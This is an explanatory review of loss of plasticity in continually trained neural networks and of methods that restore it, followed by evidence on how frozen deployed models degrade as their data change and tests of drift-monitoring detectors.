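On CIFAR-10, the warm-started residual network fitted its training images as well as the fresh one but generalised less well. Ash and Adams split the images at random, so a change of task can't explain the gap. Even a few passes through the first half of the images made generalisation worse. When the images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap widened as the data accumulated.

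Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but those warm-started networks took as long to train as fresh ones. Their final weights also had little relation to their starting weights, which suggests that they did well by losing what they had learned in the first round. Weight decay improved both kinds of network, but a gap remained. The experiments used no data augmentation (random changes to the training images) or learning-rate schedules, so the gap could be a different size in a production system.

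### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams' remedy changes every weight before each new round of training:

θ ← λθ + p

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and p is a little random noise. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms or normalisation, shrinking the weights multiplies the final scores by λ^L. The network predicts the same class, but with less confidence. With λ = 0.6 and three layers, for example, a score difference of 5 between two classes becomes 1.08, and confidence falls from 99.3% to about 75%.

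Lower confidence helps because a warm-started network already fits the old examples, so the new examples produce much larger gradients than the old ones. Shrinking the weights makes the errors on the old examples sizeable again, so the network learns from both.

In the trial with 1,000 new images per round, a λ of 0.6 gave the same accuracy as starting from random weights, in much less time. Some smaller values gave higher accuracy and were still faster. Both parts of the method mattered, because adding noise alone made training much slower and did not fully close the accuracy gap.

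Ash and Adams also pretrained networks on one set of images and then trained them on another. Compared with training from scratch, an ordinary warm start often helped when the second set was small and hurt when it was large. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of those two methods, so an engineer would not have to predict which would work better.

Dohare and colleagues tested longer sequences of tasks, shrinking the weights and adding noise to them at every training step. This preserved the network's ability to learn on Continual ImageNet but only reduced the decline on CIFAR-100. On the shuffled digits, the result depended heavily on the amount of noise. Too little had no effect, and too much worsened the loss of plasticity.

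### Continual backpropagation

Shrink and perturb disturbs useful weights along with useless ones. Dohare and colleagues designed continual backpropagation to replace only the units that contribute least. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. Add one to the age of each unit.
2. Update each unit's utility, u ← 0.99u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is usually quiet or if the next layer gives its output little weight.
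3. Multiply the number of units older than a set age, the maturity threshold, by a small replacement rate ρ. Add the result to a running total.
4. When the total exceeds one, replace the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtract one from the total. The replacement gets random incoming weights from the original starting distribution, outgoing weights of zero, and an age and utility of zero.

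The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so adding it does not change the network's outputs. If the unit is active on some inputs, training can then make it useful, which is impossible for a dead unit. The maturity threshold allows time for this training. Without it, the new unit would be the next one replaced, because its utility starts at zero.

The algorithm replaces units slowly. In the CIFAR-100 test, the last hidden layer had 512 units and ρ was 0.00001, so the total grew by about 0.005 per step and the algorithm replaced one unit roughly every 200 steps.

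Continual backpropagation performed best on Continual ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it eliminated the loss of plasticity and reached 76.13% accuracy on all 100 classes. The simulated robot kept improving for 50 million steps on the unchanging floor, where standard training had collapsed, but the researchers had to add slight weight decay because the robot's results otherwise varied greatly with the settings.

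Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component as well as gradient descent. This is open to doubt, because in their own experiments weight decay, which adds no randomness, also preserved learning on Continual ImageNet.

### Resetting units, layers or single weights

Sokar and colleagues use a simpler test to decide which units to replace. Their method, ReDo, periodically calculates every unit's dormancy score and resets those at or below a threshold, usually 0.1. As in continual backpropagation, a reset unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The number of units ReDo resets depends on how many are dormant, whereas continual backpropagation replaces units at a steady rate. ReDo also doesn't account for outgoing weights, so it may reset a weakly active unit that has a large effect on the next layer.

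Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo on 17 Atari games. Agents normally did much worse when trained with up to eight times the usual number of updates per step of play, but with ReDo they benefited from the extra updates. Making the network up to four times as wide helped only slightly. Performance collapsed when the researchers instead reset random units or the most active ones. These runs lasted 10 million frames instead of the usual 200 million to save computation.

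Nikishin and colleagues introduced a cruder method, which periodically resets the last layers of an agent's network, or all of it, and has the agent relearn from its stored experience. In Sokar and colleagues' comparison, resetting one late layer did about as well as weight decay, and ReDo did better than both. After each full-layer reset, the agent also needs a large store of past data and many updates to recover.

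Plasticity injection avoids the sudden drop. As *Plasticine* (2025), a description of shared code for such methods, explains, it replaces the output of the final layer, f(x), with

f(x) + g(x) − g₀(x)

where g is a new random layer and g₀ is an identical copy of it. The two cancel at first, so the network's answers don't change. Training then adjusts only g. The cost is a larger network.

Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, reset individual weights instead. Their method scores each weight by |w·g|, where g is here the gradient for that weight. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Weights that score below a set fraction of their layer's average get new random values. The researchers compared this with the two unit-based methods on 1,000 versions of the shuffled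 digits:

| Network | Resetting weights | Continual backpropagation | ReDo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units per layer | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| 100 units per layer, with layer normalisation | Stable | Loses plasticity | Less accurate than resetting weights |
| 10 units per layer | Stable | Early drop, then stable | Early drop, then stable |
| 10 units per layer, with layer normalisation | Stable | Steep decline | Steep decline |

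A small network has few units to spare, which may explain the early drops. The results with layer normalisation matter more for current systems, because language models use it or something similar. These results may occur because, with normalisation, replacing one unit also disturbs the others.

Resetting weights was less successful in a vision transformer that learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time. By the last task, the standard network was almost 10% less accurate than a fresh one. Most of the gap came from a scaling factor γ in layer normalisation, which had shrunk, weakening the gradients. Writing the factor as 1 + γ cut the gap to 4%. Resetting weights narrowed it further but did not close it. ReDo and continual backpropagation became unstable on the last task.

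Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept all the old classes in the training data, so they did not test forgetting. They think resets probably make forgetting worse, because the algorithms measure a unit's usefulness only on the current task. If a delivery company trained its network only on São Paulo orders, the algorithms could reset a unit that mattered only for Hong Kong.

### Penalties that hold the weights in place

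A penalty acts gradually throughout training. Weight decay, for example, pulls every weight towards zero. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes L2 Init, which pulls the weights towards their starting values θ₀ instead:

loss + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

The penalty gradually returns a weight to its starting value if the weight has little effect on the training loss, but the training loss counteracts the penalty on useful weights. The method therefore works like a slow reset of the least useful weights, and λ is the only hyperparameter to tune.

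L2 Init can also revive a dead unit, which ordinary weight decay can't. The silent unit with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −5 might have started with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 and a bias of 0. L2 Init moves all three numbers back towards those values, at which the unit responds to any positive input. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* reports significantly less loss of plasticity with L2 Init than with ordinary weight decay.

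Both penalties continue to act during training, so a strong one can limit useful changes to the network. This may be why Dohare and colleagues' robot learned only a mediocre walk with heavy weight decay.

### Raising the learning rate again

In a normalised network, each training step has less effect as the weights grow. Lyle and colleagues correct this by rescaling the weights in every layer to their original length after each update, without resetting anything. The learning rate alone then determines the effective step size. When the data change, they raise the learning rate and then lower it again, so that the network can replace old features with large steps and then refine the details with small ones.

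Researchers can raise the learning rate on a fixed schedule or when a detector finds a change in the loss. In a version of Ash and Adams' test, Lyle and colleagues first trained networks on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10, then on all of it. With rescaling and a second rise in the learning rate, the networks reached the same final accuracy whatever the size of the first set. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed either the rescaling or the second rise.

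Keeping game-playing agents able to learn was harder. With many updates per step of play, repeatedly raising the learning rate improved scores in several Atari games but made learning unstable in others, such as Seaquest. Stopping after ten cycles and continuing at a low rate gave large and more consistent improvements. With fewer updates per step, several cycles produced about the same final score as a single gradual decline in the learning rate, so the agents may only have needed some time at a low rate.

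### Balancing old knowledge and new learning

Weak resets may not restore plasticity, and strong ones erase useful knowledge. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, turn this trade-off into a problem with an exact solution. For each weight matrix W, they look for the closest matrix W̃ that meets a condition associated with easy learning:

minimise ‖W − W̃‖² subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I

The distance ‖W − W̃‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the weights, which stands for lost knowledge. The condition concerns how much the matrix stretches signals in different directions. If W stretches them by factors of 3, 1 and 0.02, it almost erases anything in the third direction. A matrix that meets the condition has a factor of 1 in every direction. The closest one is

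W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

which keeps W's directions and changes only the factors. In this example, the squared change is 2² + 0² + 0.98², or about 4.96.

Computing this exactly is slow for large matrices, so FIRE approximates it. It first divides the matrix by its overall size, then repeatedly replaces each factor s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Very small factors take longer to approach 1. A factor of 0.01 reaches only about 0.08 after five rounds.

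Han, Park and colleagues prove that meeting the condition limits dormancy and the sharpness of the loss, under assumptions such as inputs that vary equally in all directions. Their measure of lost knowledge is less convincing, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect on the answers. For example, raising a factor from 0.02 to 1 makes the signal it multiplies fifty times larger. In their image tests, however, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all after a FIRE reset but dropped sharply after a full reset.

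These tests used three pairs of datasets and networks. When training began with 10% of the images and then moved to all of them, FIRE was the most accurate on the first two pairs. On the third, which used a vision transformer, DASH was more accurate. DASH shrinks weights according to how well they align with the gradient. Networks trained with L2 Init or another penalty learned more slowly than those trained with FIRE, particularly on the first two pairs. The table shows the computing resources needed for one reset in a VGG-16 image network.

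| Method | Time | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and perturb | 0.002 seconds | 27 MB |
| FIRE | 0.06 seconds | 55 MB |
| DASH | 69 seconds | 2,834 MB |

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers applied each method once, halfway through training. FIRE beat shrink and perturb in all three Atari games. It beat a full reset in only one game and roughly matched it in the other two. Plasticity injection did poorly.

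Neither FIRE nor rewarming adds random noise to the weights, which is further evidence against Dohare and colleagues' claim that randomness is necessary. But the longest image test of FIRE had 20 stages, compared with thousands of tasks in Continual ImageNet, so noise may still be needed over longer periods.

### Why the trials disagree

Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, but all the unit-reset methods did poorly in Han, Park and colleagues' version. Those methods included Self-Normalized Resets, which replaces a unit when its activity falls far below its past level. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, which introduced the method, reports that it consistently outperformed competing methods.

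The type of network may explain part of this. For CIFAR-100, Dohare and colleagues used a residual network, while Han, Park and colleagues used a vision transformer. Vision transformers have layer normalisation, which hampered unit resets on the shuffled digits. Han, Park and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that methods for keeping a network able to fit new training data do little to improve its accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on.

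The papers also differ in how they tune the methods they compare. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) tried five strengths of L2 Init, from 0.1 to 0.00001, while Han, Park and colleagues tried only the three weakest in their image tests. Han, Park and colleagues also tried four combinations of settings for continual backpropagation, including the one Dohare and colleagues found best for CIFAR-100, so poor tuning is less likely to explain that method's results. Researchers usually know their own method best, and in most of these papers the new method performs best. Independent trials with shared code would be more reliable.

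Most of the networks in these trials are small, and many of the tests switch abruptly between unrelated tasks. The warm-start tests are closer to ordinary practice, because companies often add new data to old data of the same kind. But these tests also let the network retrain on all the old data, which makes resets look safer than they would be for a company that had deleted it. The trials help to decide which weights to start a new round of training from, but they don't help to decide when to retrain.

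### Trials on language models

Han, Park and colleagues pretrained a language model with 100 million weights on Wikipedia articles, then trained it on a mixture of those articles and other web text. FIRE did better than shrink and perturb, even though they had tuned only shrink and perturb. A full reset did worse than no reset, because the model lost more by forgetting its first training than it gained in plasticity. The experiment covered only one change of data.

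*CoPeP* (2026) tested similar methods on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, as a protein database changed over the years. Every method, including shrink and perturb, beat plain continued training. Replay, which mixes in data from earlier years and does not alter the weights directly, performed best.

Researchers have also tried resets on models with more than one billion weights. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) applied shrink and perturb to language models, including several sizes of Qwen3. Keeping between half and three quarters of the old weights worked best. Resetting almost completely to the starting weights cut the score on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, to 38.3%. Resetting every layer also lowered performance, and resetting one group of weights in the attention layers worked best. These trials covered one kind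 of further training, in which a model learns from sample answers and from preferences between answers.

The evidence for stronger weight decay in pretraining comes from models with up to four billion weights, each fine-tuned in a single stage. None of these trials trained a model with more than one billion weights on a long series of different tasks, the setting in which Dohare and colleagues' small networks lost the most ability to learn.

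## Records of deployed models as their data change

Some researchers follow a frozen model in live use to see how well it performs as the world changes. Others simulate this with dated records, by training a model on data up to some past date, freezing it and testing it on later records.

### Replaying dated records

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, replayed 32 datasets covering the weather in Basel, delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the share prices of 11 companies. They tried a linear model, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a neural network on each dataset, giving 128 model-dataset pairs.

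Each simulated deployment trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date t₀, then tested it dT days later. The measure of ageing was

E_rel = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the average squared error. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled since training.

Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the model-dataset pairs, but its form varied. Some errors grew slowly, while others stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. Some models remained accurate on average but became more erratic, producing more bad results over time. Errors could also vary with the seasons. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

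A few models hardly changed for several years. On one dataset, the linear model stayed accurate while a neural network trained on the same data began to fail after about a year.

Vela and colleagues chose records without abrupt changes in the quantity they were predicting, and they conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data. The amount of drift does not determine the damage, since the same drift harmed one model and spared another. But a frozen model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its expected error can rise only if the inputs or their correct answers have changed, though the change may not be noticeable on a graph.

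Malware changes faster, partly because its makers alter it to avoid detection. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues used 3.7 million Windows program files that the antivirus company Avast received between July and December 2019. They trained neural networks on four weeks of files at a time and tested each network on the following weeks. They set the alarm threshold so that a network would flag about one harmless file in 1,000.

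In October, networks trained in July and early August detected 60–75% of malicious files, while networks trained in September detected more than 95%. Both groups classified the same files, so harder files alone cannot explain the older networks' lower detection rate.

The decline then partly reversed. In late November even the old networks detected more than 80% of the malware without further training, presumably because the mix had moved back towards types they could recognise. Anyone who tested them only that week would have missed most of the October failure.

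### Hospital models during the pandemic

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. Several of its programmes treat the highest-scoring tenth of patients as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the model's original formula, fitted to 2016 data, to 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million veterans. Of the patients flagged as high-risk at the end of 2016, 18.3% entered hospital or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those flagged at the end of 2020. Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline before the pandemic.

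Almost all of this fall follows from a change in how common the outcome was. Among all patients, the rate fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, perhaps because quarantine measures kept people out of hospital. The model still flagged a tenth of patients, and those flags still caught about 48% of the people who went on to have the outcome. The share of flags that are correct is

share of cases caught × outcome rate / share of patients flagged

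This gives 0.484 × 3.76% / 10%, or 18.2%, for the first year and 0.478 × 2.97% / 10%, or 14.2%, for the last. The model therefore identified high-risk patients about as well as before. Consistent with this, refitting it without the inputs that had shifted most, such as the number of clinic visits, did not reduce the decline.

The extra false alarms still affected palliative care. The agency tracks how many high-risk patients receive it, and among the flagged patients who did, the share who were false positives rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020.

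The case also shows why the choice of measure matters. Medical studies often report the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The veterans' model kept a stable AUC because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether the predicted probabilities are right.

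Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed five years of data from Perth Children's Hospital. Their model estimated each child's chance of admission from information that nurses record on arrival. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many beds the hospital will need that day.

A model trained on the first year of data and then frozen had an AUC of 0.852 in 2019 and 0.799 in 2024. Over the same period, its average daily error rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6, in a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day from the emergency department. Most of the change came after January 2022, when Western Australia had its first large wave of COVID-19. The patients, their complaints, and the relation between triage priority and admission had all changed. The frozen model predicted too few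 admissions. A version retrained every week had an error of 1.8 beds in 2024.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a second Perth hospital for a model frozen after 2017. The model's average AUC rose from 0.860 in its training period to 0.875 in 2018–2023, but its bed predictions went from almost exact on average to wrong by 7.4 beds a day.

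The same split between ranking and calibration appears outside emergency care. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) followed a 2016 model of severe tooth loss through later US health surveys. By 2024 its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but it predicted about 27% more cases than occurred. Reporting only the AUC can therefore hide most of the decline in a model's performance.

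### A new hospital or an older model

A model can also perform poorly from its first day at a new site. Distinguishing this from decline over time requires repeated measurements at the same site, which researchers seldom have. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to US hospitals, released it in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

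*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. The stays fell between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Ageing is unlikely to explain the poor performance, because it appeared within about two years of the model's release.

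Part of the gap may come from how success was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which his team considered too imprecise. The model's performance also depends on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

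Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the original model again at four US health systems, including Michigan, between 2023 and 2025. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that this model has fixed coefficients, so it had gone about five more years without an update. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and even the lowest value was slightly above the first Michigan result. The comparison is rough, because studies of the model have defined sepsis in different ways, but it gives no sign of a steep decline. The differences between hospitals in the same period were much larger.

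Epic's second version, which each of the four health systems had fine-tuned on its own records, scored between 0.82 and 0.92. It did worst at the two sites made up only of specialist referral centres, where more patients develop sepsis after admission. To catch 60% of cases, one site had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. Even with the second version, a hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or send its staff too many alerts.

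The pandemic may also have changed how a widely used sepsis model performed over time. Kolla and colleagues cite research in which the model issued more alerts in the first months of the pandemic. This increase does not prove that the model became less accurate, because hospital patients were also sicker.

### Different causes, similar symptoms

Measured accuracy can fall because inputs change, the relation between inputs and answers changes, records are altered, or people react to the model. In the veterans' case, the cause was mostly a lower outcome rate. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* (2026) provides a clear example of a changed relation. Its models predicted which callers would hang up before anyone answered. After managers consolidated skill groups and adjusted staffing, models trained on the earliest calls had AUCs of only 0.32 to 0.38 on the latest ones.

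An AUC well below 0.5 means a model ranks cases in the wrong order more often than not. These models overgeneralised by still applying a relation that had roughly reversed. Adding operational data to the inputs raised one model's AUC to 0.715, even though it was still trained only on the earliest calls. Some of the apparent change in callers' behaviour was therefore a change in conditions that the first models' inputs did not capture.

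In other cases, the patients stay much the same but the records or equipment change. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic runs on medical scans. One stopped running after a change to the description attached to a type of scan, and another after a change to the system that delivered the images. A third, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often crashed on the larger images and thinner slices from new scanners. Specialists then had to outline the arteries themselves, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. These were software failures, and further training would not have fixed the first two.

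A successful model can look as if it is failing. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) points out that a good warning often leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, so the model looks worse as treatment becomes more effective. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would fall ill without treatment, and doctors prevent 30 of those illnesses. The records will show 10 correct warnings instead of 40, although the model's predictions have not got worse.

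Staff reactions to alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt staff to order both. The researchers think the effect was small because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

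### Language models after their cutoff date

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. If a country changes its prime minister a month later, the frozen model may go on naming the old one. This is concept drift, because the correct answer to the same question has changed. Questions about events after the cutoff are instead a change in the inputs. The model may have no relevant knowledge, and it can decline to answer or make something up.

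How far accuracy falls depends heavily on which questions a tester asks. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly at its training cutoff. A year later, 10% of the answers have changed, and the model gets all of those wrong. If it does as well as before on the rest, its overall accuracy is 81%. On a test of only the questions whose answers changed, it would score zero. A multiple-choice test would hide some of the loss, because the model would sometimes guess correctly.

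The decline in accuracy can begin before the training cutoff, because people go on writing about events for years and the training set has less text about its final months than will eventually exist. A fair test also has to compare questions of similar difficulty from before and after the cutoff. Otherwise, a run of obscure questions could look like forgetting or staleness.

Researchers can tell whether a model lacks knowledge or cannot use it by putting the missing facts in the prompt, as Lampinen and colleagues did with their invented celebrities. An assistant that searches the web also adds facts to its prompt, so it may answer recent questions well even though its weights are out of date. A test of the whole product then measures the search tool as much as the model.

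### How common decline is

Old models sometimes perform almost as well as new ones. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong records from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The 2008 model had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the 2017 model and 0.881 for the best, from 2013. The signs that an intensive-care patient may die seem to have changed little in that decade, though AUC does not measure whether the predicted probabilities also stayed accurate.

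The training method can matter as much as the model's age. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared old models of suicide risk with models trained in the same year as the test. After eight years, models trained with two of the methods had lost more than 17% of their AUC relative to a new model. Those trained with the paper's own method, which combines data from several earlier periods, had lost less than 8%.

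Evidence from finance is weaker. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, replayed 1.35 million loans. A model frozen at the end of 2009 averaged an AUC of 0.608 over the next nine years, compared with 0.661 for one retrained every year. But the frozen model was trained on less than three years of early loans, so it may have been weaker from the start. The paper also contains stray drafting marks, a reason for caution about its figures.

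None of these results shows what share of deployed models decline. Vela and colleagues' 91% applies to the pairs they chose and includes both slow and explosive declines. Researchers have more reason to write about a model that failed than about one that kept working, and many recent medical studies cover the pandemic, an unusually large shift. But many failures may go unrecorded. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after release.

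### Why these records say little about plasticity

The declining models in these studies had frozen weights, so their falling accuracy does not show whether they could still adapt. Avast's July networks missed October's malware because it was not in their training data. Nobody trained those same networks on October's files to test whether they could learn to detect it.

The success of the newer September networks shows that the October files were learnable, and the weekly updates in Perth show the same for hospital admissions. But neither result shows how well the old weights would have learned the new data.

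Lost plasticity is also unlikely to have caused the declines. Vela and colleagues trained each model on a single year of data, whereas Dohare and colleagues' networks deteriorated after hundreds or thousands of successive tasks. Many of the declining models were also not neural networks. The veterans' model is a logistic regression, and the one at the second Perth hospital is a collection of decision trees. Neither has hidden units that could become inactive, yet both models became less reliable when their data changed.

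Loss of plasticity could still occur in a deployed system that engineers keep updating from its old weights for years. Its accuracy might then recover more slowly, or less completely, after each successive change in the data. But the same pattern could appear if later changes were larger or harder to learn. To tell the difference, engineers would need to train a fresh network alongside the old one after each change.

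## Tests of monitoring for unfamiliar inputs and falling accuracy

A company that runs a model can monitor the model's inputs, its outputs and, once the correct answers are known, its errors. If engineers keep training the model, they can also monitor how well it learns.

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial service that checks a model's inputs, outputs and errors. The service records every request together with the prediction, and analyses the records in hourly batches. To measure accuracy, the customer has to attach an identifier to each request and later supply the right answer under the same identifier. Checking inputs doesn't require these answers, so it can reveal some faults within hours, such as a data feed that has switched from kilograms to grams.

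### Checking one input at a time

The simplest detectors flag an input when the model's confidence, usually the highest probability it gives to any answer, falls below a threshold. But an overgeneralising model is often confident. The two-input classifier trained on clues that always agreed was still 98.2% confident when they disagreed, so a 90% threshold would have missed the error.

Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d, where

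d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is a list of numbers describing the input, μ is the training average, and Σ measures how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For a single number, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If trips in the training data averaged 3 km with a standard deviation of 1 km, an 8 km trip has a distance of 5. With several numbers, the distance is also larger for unusual combinations, such as a long trip with a low delivery fee.

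The numbers in z usually come from the network's last hidden layer, so the detector can't respond to anything the network has discarded. Suppose that layer in the two-input classifier passes on only 3x₁ + x₂. Training examples then give 10 or −10, with an average of 0 if the labels are equally common. The conflicting input (3, −1) gives 8, which is closer to the average, so the detector rates it as more typical than any training example. The CoinRun agent probably failed to ask for help near a misplaced coin for a similar reason.

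In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested both kinds of detector on aerial photographs. An 18-layer network correctly classified 98.2% of images from the collection it had trained on, but only 84.4% from another collection. The confidence score separated the two collections with an AUC of 0.72, and the Mahalanobis distance with an AUC of 0.77. A confidence threshold that caught 95% of the new images also flagged 83% of the familiar ones. The network still classified most of the new images correctly, so even a perfect detector of new images would mostly have flagged correct answers.

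### Comparing batches of inputs

A difference that is too small to show in one input can be clear in a batch, because random variation matters less in a larger sample. A two-sample test checks whether two batches could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one input at a time. For the delivery company, it could work as follows:

1. Take the trip distances of n = 1,000 orders from the training data and m = 200 orders from today.
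2. For every distance x, calculate the share of old trips that are no longer than x, F_old(x), and the same share for today's trips, F_new(x).
3. Find the largest gap, D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|. If 60% of the old trips but only 45% of today's are 4 km or shorter, and no other distance gives a wider gap, D is 0.15.
4. Compare D with 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)), which is about 0.105 here. If nothing had changed, D would exceed this value about 5% of the time. Since 0.15 is larger, the monitor raises an alarm.

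The alarm means that trip distances have changed, not that the delivery estimates have got worse.

False alarms become more likely when a monitor runs many tests. If it tested 14 independent inputs each day, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it would raise at least one false alarm on 51% of days. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which brings the overall rate back to about 5% but makes real changes harder to detect.

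Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census records. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. One of the detectors was the population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring. It sorts values into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of new and old values in bin i. At the usual threshold of 0.2, the index raised alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than two with 200. The batch size explains this. With ten bins, a large reference set and no real change, the index averages about 9/m for a batch of m records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200.

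Singh also gradually increased the ages in the records. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised alarms on up to 90% of the days after the change began. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the inputs together, raised almost none at its default settings. A combined test can therefore miss a change in one input. Singh's results on the Bonferroni correction are unreliable, because the text reports a substantial reduction in false alarms but the detailed results show identical counts with and without the correction.

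Larger batches usually make real changes easier to detect. Almansour and Tonguz found this with batches of 16, 32 and 64 aerial images, though one test did well even with 16. But a larger batch takes longer to collect, which matters for a drone in flight.

### Alarms for harmless changes

Many changes in the inputs do little harm or even make the model's task easier. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors distinguish these from harmful changes. It used two models, TabPFN and TabICL, which read labelled rows of a table and then predict the labels of new rows without further training. Accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points in seven of the 14 test cases, and fell by less or rose in the other seven.

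The researchers compared 15 existing detectors with their own, called CALD. They ran each detector on batches of 128 unlabelled rows, with thresholds set to give false alarms on 5% of unchanged batches. The table shows selected results, averaged over the seven cases of each kind.

| Detector | Alarms for harmful changes | Alarms for harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 87% |
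| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 83% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

Confidence did much better here than on single aerial images, probably in part because it used a whole batch. Maximum mean discrepancy caught nearly all the harmful changes, but mainly because it raised alarms for almost everything. In one case, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, but 12 of the 15 existing detectors still raised an alarm almost every time.

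CALD trains the final part of a copy of the model for 50 steps to stay accurate on a set of familiar, labelled rows while contradicting the original model's predictions on the new batch. These objectives conflict more when the new batch is also familiar, so the copy ends with a lower error on the labelled rows when the batch is unfamiliar. CALD therefore raises an alarm when that error is unusually low.

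CALD's advantage over plain confidence was modest with TabICL and doubtful with TabPFN. For these results, the researchers chose CALD's learning rate using data from the known changes, which a company would not have in advance. They report similar average performance with a fixed rate.

A detector that uses only inputs cannot raise alarms exactly when accuracy falls. If the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, accuracy falls only when the model receives more of the cases it gets wrong, but inputs can change in many other ways. For example, if a delivery company got more short trips, which its model predicts well, a test of how far the inputs had shifted would raise an alarm even though the estimates had improved.

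*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, D3M, which draws many random variants of a model's final layer and records the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the model. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rate on familiar data. The table shows how often D3M detected three harmful changes, with a false-alarm limit of 10%.

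| Data | 10 unlabelled cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A new set of small photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

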